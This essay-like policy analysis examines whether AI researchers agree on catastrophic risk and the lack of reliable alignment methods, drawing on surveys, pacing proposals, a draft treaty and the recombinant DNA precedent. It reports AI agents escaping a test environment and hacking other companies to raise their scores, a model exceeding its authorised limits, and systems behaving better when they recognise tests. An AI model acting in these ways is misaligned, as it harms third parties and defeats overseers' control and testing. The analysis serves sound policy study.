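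A drawback of insisting on robust measures is that it gives every group a veto. If a small fourth group believed that testing would spread dangerous knowledge, no measure in the table would be robust. Somebody has to decide which threat models justify a veto, and that decision can't be derived from the two premises of the thin consensus.

Even a measure that is robust across threat models may not suit everyone who accepts the thin consensus. The threshold formula implies that someone who shares Group C's fears but puts the probability of catastrophe below 4% should oppose testing.

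Experts may be able to agree on a package even if they reject parts of it. Suppose a treaty extended the pause to rival states, and Group C then expected the pause to remove 45% of the risk. Group B would still oppose the pause by itself. But if the effects simply add up, the pause and the weights ban together would cost 30 and bring net gains of 25 for Group A, 20 for Group B and 5 for Group C. Each group would prefer to drop the part it dislikes, but could honestly say the package is better than nothing.

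To find a robust measure, each group needs causal beliefs detailed enough to estimate what the measure would do. Unlike Haas, this position doesn't require the groups to share those beliefs. An expert who thinks that catastrophe is plausible but has no idea how it would happen couldn't fill in any column of the table.

### What researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers some evidence on whether real researchers agree in this way. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could automate AI research. One fear is an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs successively better AI until the process no longer needs people.

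Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The main reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify other dangers. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." People who fear different catastrophes can therefore share this worry. This causal belief is more useful for policy than the bare claim that catastrophe is plausible, because it gives governments a reason to monitor how much AI companies have automated their research.

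The participants split over red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Even supporters saw practical problems. A precise limit, such as a score on a test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger. An abstract limit, such as "self-improvement", describes the danger better but is hard to apply, since AI already helps to write the software that its developers use. Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and one who worked at a leading AI company called verification "a nightmare". Several worried that a limit set too early would block useful work and that one set too late would be useless.

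The International Dialogues on AI Safety stated in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Stix and Maas's warning about vague agreements applies to this rule, because experts with very different threat models can support it and still disagree about whether a company breaks it when its coding assistant speeds up work on the next model.

According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, such as mandatory reports on a company's progress in automating its research. But in the results section, Field and colleagues count only five participants who clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often unprompted. Others may have favoured transparency without preferring it to thresholds, but the study doesn't report how many favoured it overall. Its appeal is understandable, since half of the 20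 participants with a clear view on the matter expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, where outsiders would learn little about them.

The sample limits what anyone can infer from these numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on the subject and eight through workshops at two large AI conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from other participants and through professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. Eleven of the 25 worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

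The interviewers looked for people with contrary views but didn't choose participants at random, and researchers already worried about automated AI research were probably more likely to agree to an interview. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude, an AI system, did some of the sorting. Krueger had helped push for the 2023 letter. The three make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers. A different mix of participants might have given different answers, since those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

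The interviews, like the example, show wide agreement about a danger, some support for transparency and a split over firm limits. But the split may have a different cause. In the example, groups oppose a measure because of their threat models. The objections to red lines that Field and colleagues report are about how to define, verify and time them, and a person could raise these whatever catastrophe she feared. The interviewers also didn't ask how much participants would give up for transparency, and people readily support measures that require little sacrifice.

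### Two proposals for slowing down

Two recent proposals differ greatly in how much agreement about causes they need. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build the most advanced models. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

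The signatories ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that these tools would be for slowing development if that became necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, also stressed that the signatories weren't calling for a change of pace now. He strongly endorsed the request, though he would have gone somewhat further.

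All three groups in the example could support this request. Group A would want to be able to slow down if alignment research falls behind, and Group B if defences against misuse aren't ready. Group C would welcome international tools because a state may be willing to slow down if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. Preparing the tools also requires small sacrifices compared with using them.

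However, the request leaves most of the hard choices open. A government could claim to have done what the signatories asked by funding research on monitoring computer chips, beginning treaty talks or merely setting up a committee. The request also does not specify an event that should trigger a slowdown. It is more specific than a call for responsible development, but much less specific than a law.

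Some people who fear AI might even oppose the tools. In six of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants worried that whoever first automates AI research could gain lasting power over everyone else. Someone with that worry might not want governments to have the means to control AI development, and some participants thought that enforcing red lines would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. If people with this worry also deserve a veto, the request is robust only if the tools include protections against abuse.

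In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a more demanding appeal from lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws. They called on leading AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, and to work together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Many people who share the thin consensus would dispute that, including those who think better defences could prevent one.

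The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is far more detailed. It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring.

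These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would make research aimed at making general AI systems more capable illegal, and coalition members could use sanctions or stronger means against anyone who continued it.

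Scher and colleagues start from something close to the thin consensus. They say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10%, and that such a risk is unacceptable. That might warrant drastic action, but to justify this particular treaty they also need a series of causal assumptions:

1. Companies are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, and nobody can count on AI systems to solve it for them.
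2. Nobody can reliably predict how much training makes a model dangerous, so the limits must be low and must take effect before a dangerous model exists.
3. Better algorithms would gradually defeat a limit on computing power, so the treaty must restrict research too.
4. Defences won't be enough, because AI is likely to make possible some attacks that are cheap to carry out and extremely hard to stop.
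5. A halt must cover every country, since otherwise the next most advanced developer would catch up and continue.
6. Building the most advanced AI will go on requiring thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor.
7. The treaty would create less danger of authoritarian rule than the present race does.

Someone can accept the thin consensus and still reject any of these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience, would presumably reject the fourth. On the limits themselves, Bommasani finds no scientific consensus about thresholds of computing power. Some researchers support them, others consider them a poor indicator of risk, and others would use them only alongside better indicators.

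The case for the ban on research depends heavily on one estimate. According to Scher and colleagues, past trends suggest that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. A year later it would take about 4 × 10²¹, too little for the treaty to require any monitoring. A halt that lasted decades would therefore have to stop algorithms from improving. But someone who expects this progress to mostly stop once companies can no longer run large experiments might support the limits on training and oppose the ban on research.

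Scher and colleagues say that people may support a halt even if misalignment doesn't concern them, because a halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states. In effect, they are claiming that the treaty is robust. But they say that humanity could probably survive those other dangers. Someone who mainly fears one of them would therefore gain less from the treaty than someone who fears misalignment, while its drawbacks would be the same. To show that the treaty is robust, they would need to show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks for that person too.

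They admit that the political will for the full treaty doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures between states. These early steps are close to what all three groups in the example could accept. But agreement on them may be brittle in the way Stix and Maas described. People who oppose a halt might support transparency by itself, but turn against it if they came to see it as a step toward one.

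### Whether robust measures are strong enough

Measures that everyone can accept may be too weak for the danger. In the example, Groups A and B think testing and reporting would lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and Group C thinks they would lower it to 9.5%. Anyone who finds a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable is unlikely to accept 9%. Members of Group A could fairly complain that the search for agreement had prevented a pause that they expect would halve the risk.

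Defenders of robust measures reply that these measures also produce evidence that may later justify stronger ones. Bommasani similarly argues that people who disagree about fundamentals can still agree on better ways to measure AI and on procedures for reducing their uncertainty.

The example gives a rough idea of what the evidence could be worth. Suppose the government thinks the three groups are equally likely to be right, and expects tests and incident reports to reveal eventually which one is. It will then adopt the pause if Group A is right or the weights ban if Group B is right, gaining 30 in either case, and will adopt neither if Group C is right. Waiting for the evidence therefore has an expected gain of 20, compared with 1.7 for adopting the weights ban at once. The evidence is worth the difference, about 18, which is nearly three times the average net gain of 6.3 from testing itself.

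This calculation assumes that the evidence arrives in time. Let w be the chance that it comes too late for the stronger measures to work. Waiting is then worth 20(1 − w), which is more than 1.7 unless w is above about 92%. A government that doesn't favour any one threat model should therefore be willing to wait, even if the evidence has a considerable chance of coming too late.

Members of Group A should see the choice differently because they already believe the pause is worth 30. If w is 50%, they should expect to lose 15 by waiting and to learn nothing new. People's views on waiting therefore depend partly on how confident they are in their own threat model, even if they agree about w.

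Scher and colleagues give several reasons to fear that w is high. Dangerous capabilities could appear without warning. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run it as well as limit training. In the meantime, more chips would spread around the world and states might build secret facilities, making a later halt harder to verify. These are good reasons to prepare for a pause before the evidence arrives, as "Pacing the Frontier" proposes. If inspectors already knew how to monitor chips, a government could act sooner after an alarming discovery, which would reduce w.

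Evidence can change minds quickly. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and then hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to try to improve their scores on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of faster AI development, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said companies might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

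But the incident didn't settle which threat model is right. The agents had escaped their developer's control, which supports Group A's fears, yet Altman wanted time for society to build defences, a remedy that suits Group B at least as well. Group C could point out that the incident is little evidence of how rival governments would behave. It is therefore optimistic to assume that evidence would eventually show which group is right, and partial evidence would be worth less than 18.

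A government also has to decide how it will respond to the evidence. If it announces in advance which test result would trigger a pause, it has drawn a red line and will face the objections that divided the researchers in the interviews. If it waits until an alarming result appears, the three groups will still disagree about what to do and will have less time to settle it.

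## How far AI researchers agree on the risk and on the lack of alignment methods

The arguments so far assume that many AI researchers hold the thin consensus. Surveys offer a partial check. In one survey from 2024, half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. In another from the same year, only 3% named existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, as their greatest worry about AI. These results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. Neither team asked whether a reliable alignment method exists, so most of the evidence on the second premise has to come from elsewhere.

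### Half of them say 10% or more

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its October 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), received answers from 2,778 researchers. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

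The wording of the question made little difference to the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four differently worded questions. The median estimate was 10% on one question and 5% on the other three. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of participants, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

AI Impacts ran the next wave in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about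 extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

There are reasons to doubt that the beliefs reported in these figures are accurate. In the same survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close. Researchers whose estimates differ by 56 years on such similar questions may not have thought hard about extinction either, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that policy can't rely much on such numbers.

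But the thin consensus requires only that researchers think the probability is non-negligible, so the most informative figure is the share of researchers above some low threshold, rather than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, almost certainly the same one, as 1%, 10% and 25%. At least three-quarters of respondents therefore put the probability at 1% or higher. At least a quarter put it at 1% or lower, and some of those presumably regard it as negligible.

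Hanania concludes from the spread of estimates that "the field can't agree on anything". A commenter on his article objected that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response. That is true for measures that require little sacrifice, but not for the earlier example of a precaution with a dangerous side effect. The threshold there was 7%, so someone who puts the risk at 17% should support the precaution, while someone who puts it at 2% should oppose it. The survey shows considerable agreement that the danger deserves attention, but much less agreement on how large a sacrifice it would justify.

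### What nine missing answers in ten could change

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If researchers who worry about extinction were more likely to reply, the survey overstates how common that worry is.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose a share q of invited researchers would give at least 10%, and each of them is k times as likely to reply as anyone else. The share of respondents giving at least 10% is then kq/(kq + 1 − q). We can set this equal to the observed 51% and solve for q. The table also repeats the calculation for answers of at least 1%, taking the observed share as 75%.

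| How much likelier worried researchers are to reply | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 51% | 75% |
| Twice as likely | 34% | 60% |
| Three times as likely | 26% | 50% |

The claim that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more is therefore fragile. The claim that most put it at 1% or more is stronger, because worried researchers would have to be three times as likely as others to reply before that majority disappeared. The bias could also run the other way if worried researchers had tired of answering such questions.

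AI Impacts has looked for this kind of bias. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Korzekwa and their co-authors found that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can directly compare the response rates of worried and unworried researchers without knowing the views of those who didn't respond.

Self-selection can have large effects on survey results. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

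The 2024 wave probably underrepresents people at the companies building the most advanced systems because, as Portfolio notes, these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Some of their employees are very worried. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both described their fear of extinction as one their colleagues share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But nobody has surveyed those colleagues, and the ones who disagree have less reason to post about it.

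### Why only 3% name it as their greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked AI researchers about their worries without suggesting any answers. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large online archive. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who began the survey. Only 5,318, or about 5.3% of those invited, finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

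O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4%. They think a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI, and they see these results as a corrective.

The result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures. A homeowner might think there is a 10% chance that a flood will destroy her house one day and still worry most about the damp in the kitchen, because the damp is certain and she has to live with it now. AI Impacts' general question about extinction also has no deadline, so a researcher could give a high figure while expecting the danger to come long after she retires.

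Participants in AI Impacts' own survey ranked their worries in much the same order. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to Portfolio. For a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals, the figure was 46%. Presumably far fewer would have chosen the powerful system if they could name only one worry. But 46% is a large minority, and a question that allows only one answer leaves out people's second concerns.

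The categories also divide up the fear of catastrophe. The London team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), human disempowerment (1.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%) separately from the 3% for existential threat. One answer under disempowerment predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts asked about. Some answers fell into more than one category, so all five together cover at most 12%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story".

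A respondent who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon would probably be counted under malicious use, however many deaths she expects. Karanam found that few respondents who worried about misuse described a particular case, so it's impossible to tell how many had this fear. Only 0.2% of answers were in the category of international competition and conflict, which covers fear of a race between states.

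O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. That is a reasonable objection to using the answers as forecasts. A question that mentions extinction may also lead people to give a figure for something they had never considered. But the question O'Donovan and colleagues chose instead measures priorities. A researcher's answer to it doesn't show whether she thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible, so the 3% can't refute the thin consensus.

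More important for the argument about precaution, about 87% of respondents to their survey thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. People can believe this and still fear catastrophe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of participants expected machines better than people at every task to do more good than harm, and nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle applies only when people care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and most AI researchers seem to care a good deal about it. Many could therefore accept that catastrophe is plausible and still reject that particular argument for caution.

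### Agreement on concern without agreement on how AI behaves

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a smaller group about the reasoning behind such views. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, again about 10%. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The others included doctoral students, some of Field's professional contacts, and AI safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the work. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about 9% were safety researchers.

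In Field's survey, 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the detailed results). This statement is easier to accept than the first premise, because someone can think a danger is remote and still want the people who build the technology to keep it in mind. The survey also found that 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Field did not define catastrophic risk in the statement about researchers. One respondent complained that people imagine a rogue AI when the danger is slow damage to society from things like fake news and inequality.

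Respondents disagreed much more about how advanced AI would behave. About half (51%) thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. But 37% thought future systems would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. These beliefs concern what would cause people to lose control of AI, and Haas thought experts needed to share causal beliefs of this kind.

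Many respondents also didn't know about instrumental convergence, the main theoretical argument for expecting such drives. It holds that systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying in operation and gaining resources. Field writes in the abstract that 21% had heard of it, but according to the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest presumably knew a little.

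Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research, since people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation may run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's experiment gives the suggestion little support. Participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. However, the groups were small, and a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind.

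Researchers also disagree about remedies. In the 2024 wave of AI Impacts' survey, participants chose the global pace of AI development that would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the same. Yet 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Similarly, participants in the 25 interviews about automated AI research mostly shared a worry but disagreed about firm limits.

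### What counts as a catastrophe

People who work on AI risk give high estimates of the risk even for the next few years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

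The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments take no further steps against AI's dangers. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. These averages are close to those in AI Impacts' surveys, but they cover only five years, while AI Impacts' general question set no deadline.

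These estimates are so high for such a short period partly because Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe much more broadly, as an outcome that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. A widespread software failure could plausibly cost that much without killing anyone, and it would not be comparable to a nuclear war. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments in which catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

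The choice of experts probably raised the numbers too. Participants needed experience or publications in AI governance, safety or risk, and they rated only the dangers in their own areas of expertise. As few as 34 people rated some dangers. The team could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do.

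It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 estimates, because the categories overlap. A single biological attack, for example, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would put the probability of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. In a press release about the study, GlobeNewswire (2026) warns against adding the estimates up.

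The experts disagreed about which risks were most concerning. When each chose their top three, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Power centralisation followed with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. This is strong evidence that consensus is limited even among specialists, because these experts had read one another's reasons over three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues also asked what would happen if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The experts' average estimate then fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competition. In the threshold formula, these reductions correspond to a large e, roughly 0.4 or 0.6. But the question didn't specify the efforts, and different experts may have imagined different policies. A government could therefore learn from the answers that experts believe something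 would help, but not which policies to adopt.

### Whether a reliable alignment method exists

General surveys of AI researchers are weak evidence on whether alignment methods are lacking. A third of Field's respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, so their opinions on whether anyone has solved it shouldn't count for much either way. Specialists' reports and the results of companies' attempts to control their own systems are better evidence.

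Bengio and his colleagues call alignment an unsolved problem, and Pachocki at OpenAI and Hubinger at Anthropic in effect say the same. Pachocki's and Hubinger's admissions are more credible because their employers would gain from telling customers and regulators the opposite. The two may still have exaggerated, since warnings can make a product seem powerful, but a company would be unlikely to advertise a product by saying it can't control it.

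Events in 2026 support this. In September, two months after the escape of its agents became public, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The decision may show that a leading developer with strong commercial reasons to succeed could not make its newest model stay within bounds. It may also show that testing works, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since the company found the fault and held the model back. Both could be right, because a test can be valuable for finding a fault without showing developers how to build systems free of it.

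An Anthropic paper published in August 2026 provides evidence for the other side. In it, automated researchers (AI systems that do research) mitigated ten target failures. The result is promising because it suggests that AI progress could speed up alignment work as well as make the problem harder. It also fits the view of some researchers, reported by Transformer, that the field is most of the way to a solution. Whether the result counts against the second premise depends on what "reliable" means.

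A method that repairs known faults one at a time can be very useful without being reliable. To justify giving a powerful system wide access to important computers, an alignment method would have to do four things:

1. It would have to prevent failures that nobody had identified beforehand, as well as those on a list.
2. It would have to keep working on systems more capable than the ones its inventors tested.
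3. Its users would need a way to check that it had worked, even if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.
4. The remaining rate of failure would have to be low enough for the job.

The last of these requires a very large number of tests. If a system has a chance f of failing seriously in any one task, the chance of seeing no serious failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/f, so testers need about 3/f tests without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below f. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million tests. A widely used system might carry out that many tasks in a day, so even a one-in-a-million rate could mean several serious failures daily.

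The calculation also depends on the tests resembling real use. If a system recognises tests and behaves better in them, three million successes may be weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as an understanding of the system's internal workings good enough to explain why it behaves well.

By this standard the second premise is true at present. Repairing ten chosen failures is mainly relevant to the first condition, and only indirectly, since people or machines have to identify a failure before they can target it. But the standard is strict, and society uses many technologies that would not meet it. An assistant that drafts letters doesn't need a failure rate of one in a million, and existing methods are evidently good enough for much ordinary work. Governments should therefore apply the premise mostly to systems with a lot of power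 or independence.

The Delphi panel's views are consistent with this. According to Saeri and colleagues, the panel's average estimate for catastrophe from misaligned AI fell from 17% to 9% with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. The experts apparently expect partial remedies to roughly halve the risk within five years, but not to solve the problem.

### An unusual list of authors

In September 2026 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, and Hinton and Bengio have criticised the industry for years, so a paper by all four deserves attention. The Brazilian magazine Exame described what appears to be the same paper, by more than 20 researchers, and reported that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could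 automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

This goes further than the one-sentence letter of 2023, because it gives a mechanism by which AI could improve quickly and a date against which people can check the forecast. But the forecast is heavily qualified, and it covers what AI will be able to do, not what harm would follow. Automated researchers could help a terrorist design a weapon, give one state a decisive lead, produce systems that nobody can control, or find a way to align such systems. Someone who expects AI to automate months-long projects by 2028 has a reason to think governments have little time, whichever of these outcomes she expects. She would need another argument to choose between a treaty, a pause and better defences.

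### Which experts hold which premise

Most researchers who publish at leading AI conferences probably accept the first premise, if "non-negligible" means a chance of about 1% or more. About half of those who answered in late 2024 gave a chance of 10% or more, but if there was a moderate bias in who replied, the true share would be about a third. A substantial group dissents at every threshold, so the view is better described as a common opinion than as a consensus of AI researchers. It coexists with optimism about AI's benefits and greater worry about other things. Specialists in AI risk accept the premise more widely, but this is partly because they were chosen for already working on the subject, and partly because expensive accidents were counted as catastrophes.

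The second premise has stronger support than the first, but from a narrower group. Most people who work on alignment, including some at the companies with the most to lose by admitting it, accept that no method is reliable for very powerful systems, although a minority think a solution is close. Nobody has shown that the wider field agrees, and many AI researchers don't know the problem well enough to judge.

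None of these surveys measures how many researchers accept both premises, which is what the thin consensus requires. That share can't be larger than the share who accept the first, and it could be much smaller, since many who worry about catastrophe are thinking of misuse and may never have considered whether alignment works. A minister who hears that "AI researchers agree" on both points should therefore ask which researchers, because the large group and the well-informed group are made up of different people.

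## What made earlier expert warnings effective

Surveys can show how many researchers are worried, but not whether anyone will act on a danger that experts can only partly explain. Earlier warnings about new technologies offer some evidence, because experts have warned about recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer, mirror life and heritable genome editing with little or no data on the harm itself. In each case it matters whether experts agreed on how the harm would happen, whether a measure followed from their explanation, whether anyone adopted it, and what else could explain the outcome.

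### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the DNA as it multiplies. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces the worry about this work to the biochemist Paul Berg's research with DNA from SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, pointed out that *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so laboratory workers might be at risk if the tumour genes got into the bacteria. Berg held off further work because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe.

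In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the recombinant DNA technique.

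The letter resembles a thin consensus in some ways, because the signatories had little data and couldn't say which experiments, if any, would produce a dangerous microbe. But they explained how harm might spread. *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so an altered strain that reached someone's gut might pass on its new genes.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that participants might assess the risks differently, though few if any thought the technique was free from risk. They concluded that most of the work could resume if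 the containment for each experiment matched its estimated danger.

They described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and filtered or burned the exhaust air. Experiments that joined DNA from bacteria known to exchange genes naturally could take place at the lowest level. DNA from warm-blooded animals required the second-highest level, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, still had to wait.

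Berg and colleagues admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They didn't know how well laboratory bacteria survived outside, or whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Containment made sense anyway because nearly all the harms they feared began with an organism escaping from a laboratory or infecting someone who worked there. An expert who feared cancer and one who feared untreatable infections could both support the same air lock, as long as they agreed that it made an escape less likely.

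Participants at the meeting also came up with a new measure, which was to breed bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that combined this measure with physical barriers. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain in which, on average, only one cell in 100 million would survive outside.

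The scientists still needed physical barriers because some cells of the weakened *E. coli* strain could survive a spill. A dense culture contains about a billion cells per millilitre, and about one in 100 million would survive. That means about 10 survivors if a researcher spilled one millilitre, and about 100,000 if ten litres escaped. At Asilomar the scientists had postponed experiments that used more than ten litres of culture to make potentially harmful products.

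The guidelines had limited legal force. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the first version bound only research that the NIH supported, though other federal agencies later adopted it and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress proposed laws, but none passed. By 1978 the guidelines had turned out to be stricter than necessary, and the NIH relaxed them over the following years because researchers had found that the dangers were minimal.

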